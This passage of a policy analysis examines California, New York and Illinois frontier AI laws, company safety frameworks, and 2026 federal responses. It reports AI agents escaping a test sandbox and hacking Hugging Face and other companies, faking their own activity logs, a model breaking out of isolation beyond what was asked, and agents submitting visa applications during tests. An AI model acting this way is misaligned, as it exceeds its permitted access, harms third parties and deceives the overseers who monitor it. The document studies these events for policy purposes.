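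The need for such protection had become obvious in May 2024, when the public learned that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees' equity. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using agreements that prevented criticism over risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

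Little documentary evidence links SB 53's clause to this dispute, although the timing and the anonymous channel suggest a connection, and the dispute may well have helped legislators see the problem. The privacy committee's account of the clause cited the working group and did not mention the exit agreements or the letter, though the committee left the detailed analysis to the Assembly's judiciary committee. The working group argued that existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of law, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. The group can't have been the original source of the protections either, because SB 1047 had included whistleblower protections before the group existed.

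The clause also fits the dispute less well than it seems to. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem. It offers little obvious help to a former employee who criticises the company in a newspaper, the kind of person OpenAI's agreements could punish. It also offers little obvious help to contractors, some of whom test models for dangerous abilities.

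Advocacy by employees therefore succeeded only partly, at most. The law includes something close to the internal reporting channel they wanted and protects reports to the authorities, but it does not protect public criticism.

### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

Anthropic's February 2026 review is the most direct statement by any developer on whether a safety framework influenced law. In it, Anthropic concluded that the principles behind its policy and similar ones had helped to inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, and said that it had set out to encourage such rules.

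A company has an obvious reason to claim credit for popular safety laws. Williams and Freund, writing from outside the company, similarly described company frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules, and the contents of SB 53 partly support them. But this is stronger evidence for the influence of developers' frameworks in general than of Anthropic's in particular, because by 2025 legislators could find the same features in documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. Anthropic's distinctive contribution was to publish its framework first and then endorse the bill.

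The review is more informative about what failed. Anthropic had expected its capability thresholds to produce agreement about danger, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve this, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. It is hard for a company to persuade a government to act on a threshold when the company isn't sure the threshold has been reached.

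It also found that government had moved slowly and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level. The order of events in California fits this account. Legislators passed SB 53 before any model had crossed an agreed danger line. They copied companies' practice of publishing safety frameworks without waiting for the evidence those frameworks were supposed to produce.

These admissions are more believable than the claim of success because they count against a policy Anthropic had promoted for years. But they also served the company's interests, since it used the ambiguous thresholds and the lack of government action to explain why it was loosening its commitments in the same announcement.

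### The pledge to pause

Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause, the best-known part of its policy. It reasoned that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. Some demanding protections, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not weaken the protections it already had in place.

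The pledge had exceptions from the start. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second allowed this if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would pause. They still thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the pledge would have damaged its reputation.

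SB 53 was in force by then, but it almost certainly would not have prevented the change. The law allows a large developer to revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons the day it announced the revision. Since January, it had also used its separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, rather than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as voluntary.

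If a company broke a pledge that was still in its legally required framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty, but the company could avoid one by changing the framework first. Anthropic's claim that commitments could no longer disappear quietly was accurate, but companies could still drop them openly. SB 1047's ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks would have constrained developers more, because they could not have removed it by editing their own frameworks.

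A law that binds companies to their own promises may encourage them to promise less. A developer has good reason to put its ambitious goals in a voluntary policy and only what it is sure of achieving in the binding one. Anthropic has a separate document for each, which makes this easy, though the company described the separation as a way to let its voluntary policy go beyond the law.

Some evidence also supports the law. Anthropic's revised policy no longer lists radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations. The compliance framework it published for SB 53 covers all of these, as expected given the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. The law did not preserve the pledge to pause, but it gave Anthropic a reason to keep assessing risks that were no longer in its voluntary policy.

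### Enforcement since January 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that, for a model with that classification, the framework required extra protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

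OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group whose affiliate had co-sponsored SB 53, considered the wording unambiguous.

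The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public penalty appears to have followed. The dispute shows how a company can benefit from writing the rule it has to follow, since OpenAI drafted the framework, chose the tests and then interpreted the unclear passage. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said a violation would be embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little.

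A much larger case began after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, and sued on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and obstructed the investigation. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

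Misleading statements and broken safety policies are among the main subjects of SB 53, but the complaint's title page cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices generally, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle form part of such a claim. However, the state requests penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, rather than the $1 million available under SB 53.

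The state likely relied on older laws partly because SB 53 regulates what developers disclose and whether they follow their own plans, but doesn't directly require them to keep a test environment secure. A nuisance claim lets the state argue that the testing itself was dangerous. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and that the case could compel a fuller account of what happened. A monitoring order would impose the kind of specific safety requirement that the legislature left out of SB 53.

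By then, OpenAI had asked for some of these requirements itself. In August 2026 it called for amendments to SB 53 that would make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and strengthen security throughout development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Engadget also reported that OpenAI had opposed "the bill in 2024", which must refer to SB 1047, since SB 53 did not exist until 2025. OpenAI was already strengthening its own monitoring after the attack, so it had much the same motive as Anthropic for wanting a common rule. But it took a public failure for OpenAI to ask for these changes, and it did so while the state was examining its conduct.

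Most of what SB 53 has produced is not public. The law exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports to the attorney general and summaries of internal risk from California's public records rules. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether developers have been reporting incidents as required, or whether any employee has used the law's whistleblower protections.

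## New York and Illinois: incident reporting and audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53 in California. The RAISE Act's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, wanted to turn companies' promises into legal duties. *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, a New York State Senate press release, noted that many major AI companies had voluntarily committed to create safety plans but that no law required them to.

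The bill also went well beyond those plans. The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for developing and testing it, so the ban would have applied to models that a developer never sold. Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

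The text the legislature passed contained no audit requirement. Earlier drafts had one, but it was removed before the vote, so any lobbying that led to its removal must have happened before then. Some accounts nevertheless blame the governor. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), for example, says New York passed an audit rule and then quietly removed it after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence.

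### The governor's rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators had agreed to replace most of it. New York governors often do this through a "chapter amendment", a second bill that changes a law they have just signed. In a memo reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul called the changes "certain clarifications", but the second bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the entire new article and replaced it. It passed the legislature on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

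Much of the replacement text came from California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Even the statement of legislative intent, which calls on developers to take "due care", closely matches California's. Shared advisers can explain similar ideas in the two laws, but not so easily pages of identical wording, especially since California had enacted it months earlier.

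Company practice therefore influenced New York's final law through California's SB 53. AGORA's unofficial copy of that statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that major developers had already made it "an industry best practice" to publish frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently. New York adopted the rules that California had based on this practice and dropped its own ban on unsafe releases.

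| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the strictest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Unsafe models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
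| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The change from spending to revenue matters most for well-funded start-ups. A company that had spent $200 million on training but sold nothing would have faced every duty in the June text. Under the final text, it would only have to report incidents, publish basic facts about its models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

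The rewrite strengthened some parts of the bill. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It also created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, with large developers paying towards the cost, whereas California gave the work to its existing emergency agency.

The June text would have taken effect in March 2026. Because the replacement set a later start date, New York had no reporting duty in force that July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

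### When a stolen model must be reported

Press accounts of these laws have focused on whether a developer must warn the state before anyone gets hurt. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* reported that SB 53 requires reports only in cases of physical harm, while New York's bill, as it then stood, would also have required them for potential risks. If that account is right, New York gave up the requirement to report potential risks when it adopted California's definition. The statutes mostly support this reading, with one important exception.

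Suppose a developer discovers that criminals have copied the weights of its most capable model, which could help them make a biological weapon. They haven't used the model yet, and nobody has been hurt.

Under the June text, theft of weights was a reportable safety incident if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A developer might argue that some thefts don't meet this test, such as an employee taking a copy home and returning it the next day. That argument would be much harder to make if criminals had a model that can help make weapons. The developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

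Under SB 53, theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The final New York definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), uses the same words, so neither law would require a report of a theft that caused no death or injury.

Both laws also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. A theft that has injured nobody doesn't qualify, so the rule doesn't cover it, even if the thieves are dangerous.

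Now suppose the thieves use the model to injure someone 60 days after the developer discovers the theft, and the developer learns of the injury the same day it happens.

| Law | Latest day for the report to the state |
|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Day 3 |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Day 63 |
| SB 53 | Day 75 |

If more injuries were imminent on day 60, either law enacted so far would require the developer to alert the police or another appropriate authority by day 61. New York's shorter deadline gets a report to the state 12 days sooner than California's, but the narrower definition delays that report by 60 days.

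The exception is deception by the model itself. Under both SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. This applies even if no one is injured. If a model copied out its own weights and hid this from its developer, the developer would probably have to report it. So ITPro's summary goes a little too far, but it is right about ordinary theft. Such theft is a plausible danger, and companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would guard against it.

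A smaller change in the final text favoured early reporting. In Hochul's memo, the 72 hours ran from the company's determination that an incident had occurred, which would have let a company delay its report by putting off that determination. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, as the June bill had allowed.

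At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributed this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But the exclusion appears only in the definition's clause on deception and covers only tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

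That leaves some doubt about Snow's answer. METR's investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. METR published this in late August, so Snow may not have known about it. The state could still conclude that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since that phrase is open to interpretation. New York's June text would probably have required a report, because it also covered models acting without a user's request if this showed an increased risk of critical harm.

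### The campaign against the bill

In August 2025, two months after the RAISE Act passed, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that wanted one national framework for AI and opposed separate state rules. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

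In November it chose Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target and cited the RAISE Act as a reason. Hochul was still deciding what to do with the bill. Critics suspected that technology industry donations had also influenced her, since she faced re-election in 2026. She denied this.

She publicly defended the rewrite as building on California's law, so that two leading technology states would have a common standard. This argument is reasonable because developers release the same model across the country. If each state defines an incident differently, a company's lawyers have to analyse the same event several times while its engineers are trying to contain it.

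Uniformity is a good reason to align definitions and paperwork, but a less convincing one for some of the other changes. A developer can satisfy two states with different safety rules by following the stricter one. A company that obeys the law pays no fine, whether the penalty is $10 million or $1 million, so uniformity doesn't explain why New York had to cut its penalties by 90%.

Hochul may also have been worried about Washington. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that the White House had recently issued an executive order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding over their AI laws. Hochul still signed the bill, but she may have thought a law modelled on one California had already enacted would be easier to defend.

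No one can say how much each of these mattered. Leading the Future can't have influenced the June vote, because it didn't exist yet. It could have influenced the rewrite, and the attack on Bores was also a warning to other ambitious legislators. But Hochul had SB 53 as an alternative once Newsom signed it in September, and she might have preferred it even if nobody had donated.

No single explanation fits the final text well, but it looks more like a compromise with legislators who wanted to keep part of their bill. Hochul would have had little reason to keep the 72-hour deadline or create an office that developers help pay for if she had been acting only for the industry, and if she had cared only about uniformity, she could have copied California's 15 days. To establish who obtained which change, a researcher would need the drafts her office and the legislature exchanged and a record of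 her staff's meetings, similar to the documents Peeters and colleagues had for the tobacco directive.

### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It uses the same basic law as California and New York but adds an annual audit, a requirement those states had dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit a significant step beyond the other two states.

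The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly follows the California and New York laws. It uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and requires a safety framework that covers the same ten subjects. It has New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties of $1 million and $3 million, along with whistleblower protections like California's, which New York left out. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also the same, so a developer in Illinois would not have to report the stolen model either.

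From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and explain how the auditor reached its findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

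An auditor would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI interpreted the ambiguous wording of its own framework. The Illinois law would require an outside auditor to state whether the company had substantially complied. But the audit doesn't test whether the framework is any good, so a developer could still pass by promising very little.

The law gives auditors much better access than outside investigators have had. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period. They also agreed, at the company's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, Mission Local reported. An Illinois auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The developer can require auditors to read documents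 on its premises and can restrict note-taking, but it can't exclude part of the audit on its own.

The audit rules still have weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact it for them too, for example to protect trade secrets. New York's June bill was stronger here because it gave the state access to safety protocols with only the redactions that federal law required.

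The Illinois legislature took some care to protect the audit from weaker federal rules. All three states let developers meet state reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules, but Illinois accepts federal rules only if they also require comparable independent audits. Congress could still override the law through preemption.

### Who supported the audits

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 in the Illinois legislature, according to the Springfield Business Journal. TechNet, which had also fought parts of SB 53, objected to the bill's audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on May 20 that the audits would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes fierce lobbying against the bill by the technology industry, excluding OpenAI and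 Anthropic.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. According to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), it did not publicly support SB 53 either, even though that bill had no audits. By May 2026, however, it was supporting a bill that included audits.

The Hugging Face attack can't explain this, since Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, ten days after Pritzker signed the law. One earlier warning came that spring. According to KQED, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos broke out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to, then went further than the researcher had asked. Concern about such models may have made audits easier to accept, but there is no direct evidence that it changed OpenAI's mind.

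Existing practice better explains the companies' support, but not fully. SB 53 already required OpenAI and Anthropic to follow their safety frameworks, so an audit would add some cost and embarrassment but no new safety standard. The audits would also apply to their largest rivals. The first audits were about 18 months away, but OpenAI had not publicly supported SB 53 despite an even later start date.

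OpenAI may also have preferred audits to lawsuits. The blog anintent reports that OpenAI had earlier supported another Illinois bill, which would have let AI developers avoid liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. This is weak evidence because the blog relies on another website for the claim. If the report is correct, OpenAI may have supported SB 315 more because it feared the alternatives than because it welcomed outside scrutiny.

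Anthropic had also changed its position. It had not asked for audits in SB 53, but when Pritzker signed SB 315, its state and local government team praised the combination of transparency rules and "independent verification", StateScoop reported.

A role for public pressure is harder to find. Politicians of both parties supported SB 315, and developers may have backed it partly because they expected it to pass anyway. Still, the audit requirement became law in the state where two leading developers supported it, after failing in two states where TechNet and its allies faced less opposition from within the industry. Three states are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the view of the expert who told Wei and colleagues that industry consensus was the biggest channel of influence.

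### California returns to the subject

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment of AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, provides for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems and sets requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. It also establishes a commission to write voluntary safety standards, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

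These laws address part of TechNet's complaint in Illinois, that nobody had established standards or credentials for this work. But SB 813's framework is voluntary and AB 1405 deals with auditors' credentials, so neither restores the mandatory audit that legislators had cut from SB 53. At the August hearing on the Hugging Face attack, Bauer-Kahan had said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her registry will help companies find an auditor who can check their compliance, but it won't require them to hire one.

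Anthropic endorsed the two bills in August. OpenAI announced its support hours before Newsom signed them, too late to help them through the legislature. In its statement, OpenAI described "a new chapter in AI capabilities". When asked about a researcher's warnings, Newsom said recent incidents had reinforced the need for safeguards.

The summer's incidents probably made the bills easier to sign and more attractive to endorse, but the idea was older. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney attributed SB 813 to a recommendation by the governor's expert group, which had reported in June 2025, more than a year before the attack. The companies also gave up very little by supporting the bills, since both had already backed a compulsory audit in Illinois and California's was only voluntary.

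## Company disclosures, AI incidents and the government response in 2026

Transparency laws like those in California and New York are based on the assumption that governments will act once they know more about what AI models can do. The Trump administration was a hard test of that assumption because it took office promising to leave AI developers alone. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models was dangerously good at finding weaknesses in software, and over the summer AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems. The administration reacted, at times forcefully, but by the start of December it had not adopted a general, legally binding safety rule for developers.

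### What Mythos changed in Washington

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of unpatched flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026). Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use it at first.

On April 17, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and other officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and discussed Mythos among other things. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Mythos led the administration to speed up work on AI security that it had already begun. Anthropic therefore added urgency to a subject already on the agenda. OpenAI's announcement of a similar system, GPT-5.5-Cyber, may have helped, because officials could no longer treat the danger as one company's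 claim about its own product.

For a few weeks the administration considered a policy close to licensing. The National Law Review reported that in early May the administration was thinking about requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to a Food and Drug Administration review. Officials had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and an early draft of it would have made the review mandatory.

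Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body within NIST, was signing voluntary agreements with developers that let it evaluate their models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The government needed no new legal power to do this because the developers had consented.

By late May the administration had given up on mandatory review. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes a draft that explicitly ruled out licensing and only invited developers to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, still lobbied against it overnight, and Trump cancelled the signing ceremony after inviting executives to attend. He said he didn't want a "blocker" that might make America lose its lead over China.

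Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2 that cut the review from 90 days to 30. The texts from just before and just after the lobbying campaign suggest that it won the shorter review. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) instead describes the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Both accounts could be true, since the lobbyists gave one side a reason to reopen that argument.

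The larger retreat, from mandatory to voluntary review, happened before the overnight campaign, and it is less clear who was responsible. Legal limits may have mattered more than lobbying. Just Security, a website on national security law, noted that the administration could not have lawfully created a licensing system without authority from an existing or new statute.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the full text of the order, makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer that takes part gives the government access first, and then the developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who can use the model before everyone else. This closely resembles how Anthropic had released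 Mythos, with the government added as the first recipient. Participation is optional, however, so a developer could still legally release a dangerous model without telling the government.

### From voluntary review to export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the general public, was a version of the same technology with more safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received an export control directive at 5:21 that afternoon. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for every customer.

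Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other companies' models could find too. It also said that the government had helped test the safeguards before the release and that the directive gave no details of the concern. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which has a large financial stake in the matter, and officials did not publish the evidence needed to check it.

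Anthropic restored access to Fable at the end of June, after just over two weeks offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a breach of a model's safeguards is. The June order had made early access voluntary, but Anthropic promised it after the government had shown it could take a model off the market in an afternoon.

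OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal directive. On June 26 it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. According to the risk consultancy RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this process should not become "the long-term default" but was the best way to get the models to more people.

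Critics with quite different politics concluded that the government was now licensing models in practice. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had set up an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later reached much the same view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The government had intervened only twice, but that was enough for every other developer to see what might happen if it declined to take part.

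The rules of this system are still largely secret. An official said in early August that the administration had finalised the testing framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House still had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out at that time that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or whether developers could still share those models with other governments. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so the public can read more about how those companies say they judge a model than about how the federal government does.

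These events give developers little reason to be candid. Anthropic said openly when it released Fable that someone would probably find a way around the safeguards eventually, and the government withdrew the model over a finding that Anthropic considered far less serious than such a bypass. However, the pressure on OpenAI suggests that the administration was reacting to powerful models in general, not simply punishing the company that had disclosed the most about its own.

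Anthropic responded to the directive by asking for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The government had used that power without the process Anthropic wanted.

### The dispute over military use

Anthropic already had a bad relationship with part of the government. Early in 2026 it insisted on limits in its contracts with the Defense Department and refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Like Google's 2018 promise, which it dropped in 2025, this was a company's own rule about how its technology should be used.

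Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded in March by moving to remove Anthropic from military work, and his department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, so it threatened the company's business with firms that had no part in the dispute. Anthropic sued to overturn the label, and the case was still unresolved in June.

A company's rule can evidently provoke hostile policy towards that company, but it is less clear that it can provoke a hostile rule for the whole industry. The National Law Review reported that the order under discussion in May might restrict companies' efforts to stop the government using their models and tighten the terms on which the government could end contracts. The timing suggests that officials had Anthropic in mind. But the order Trump signed contains no such provisions, so any general policy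 the dispute may have produced got no further than the planning of that order.

The hostility varied within the government. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, kept working with Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Officials who needed to find security holes in government networks had good reason to want Mythos, regardless of what Hegseth thought of the company's contract terms.

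Anthropic's earlier dispute with the military may have made officials less patient with the company by the time of the June directive, but it isn't needed to explain why they worried about the model. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that government involvement in releases could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration, and Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But the government let Anthropic resume within weeks and put similar pressure on OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the military.

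Legislators in three states had readily copied Anthropic's practice of publishing a safety framework, which constrained only AI developers. The rule on military use constrained a government department, which treated the rule as a threat.

### The summer's incidents and how they came out

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed cases of its own. By September 10, CBS News was carrying a report on another Anthropic hacking incident, "the fourth of its kind", alongside the headline *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The table shows how the public learned about each of the year's main events.

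| What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|
| Mythos found thousands of software flaws | Anthropic announced it in April |
| The government learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic announced the directive on June 12 |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| Anthropic's agents hacked into other companies' systems | Anthropic disclosed it |
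| Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications | The New York Times reported it in October |

Only the developer could have told the public about Mythos, since nobody else had the model. When another organisation is attacked, however, the victim may notice and has its own reasons to speak. Because Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI could decide how much to explain but not whether the public would hear about it. The Anthropic hacking cases are better evidence that a company will report its own failures, although Anthropic knew by then that victims and journalists were looking for them.

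The visa applications would probably not have counted as an incident under the California and New York laws, because nobody was hurt. Twenty half-finished forms are a minor nuisance, but they show that an AI system in testing can reach a government department without either the developer or the department stopping it. A rule limited to injuries would miss most such warnings.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more information about how companies use models internally.

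People in the industry were also asking for restraint. AI company staff issued a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and developers paused some of their training. In September Amodei published an essay in favour of a slower pace, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. An industry's largest companies rarely ask for regulation so directly, and some of them had fought much weaker bills two years earlier. The companies were also under pressure because the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun inquiries.

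Those inquiries matter partly because Congress and the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack within limits that OpenAI had set. An official investigator can ask about the safeguards that OpenAI excluded from that review, as California's attorney general has tried to do by subpoena.

### The accord of September 29

The federal government responded to the incidents mainly with a one-page set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended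 the meeting but did not sign.

The companies promised four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

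The first layer includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which must be a response to the summer's incidents. The companies' 2023 promises on testing included nothing so specific.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test models. All the reports the accord describes go to the company's board, and none of its four layers involves telling the government or the public about a failure. A developer could have another incident like the one at Hugging Face, report it fully to its board but to no one else, and still comply with the accord.

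Several of the companies had asked for more than this.

| What developers had asked for in 2026 | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
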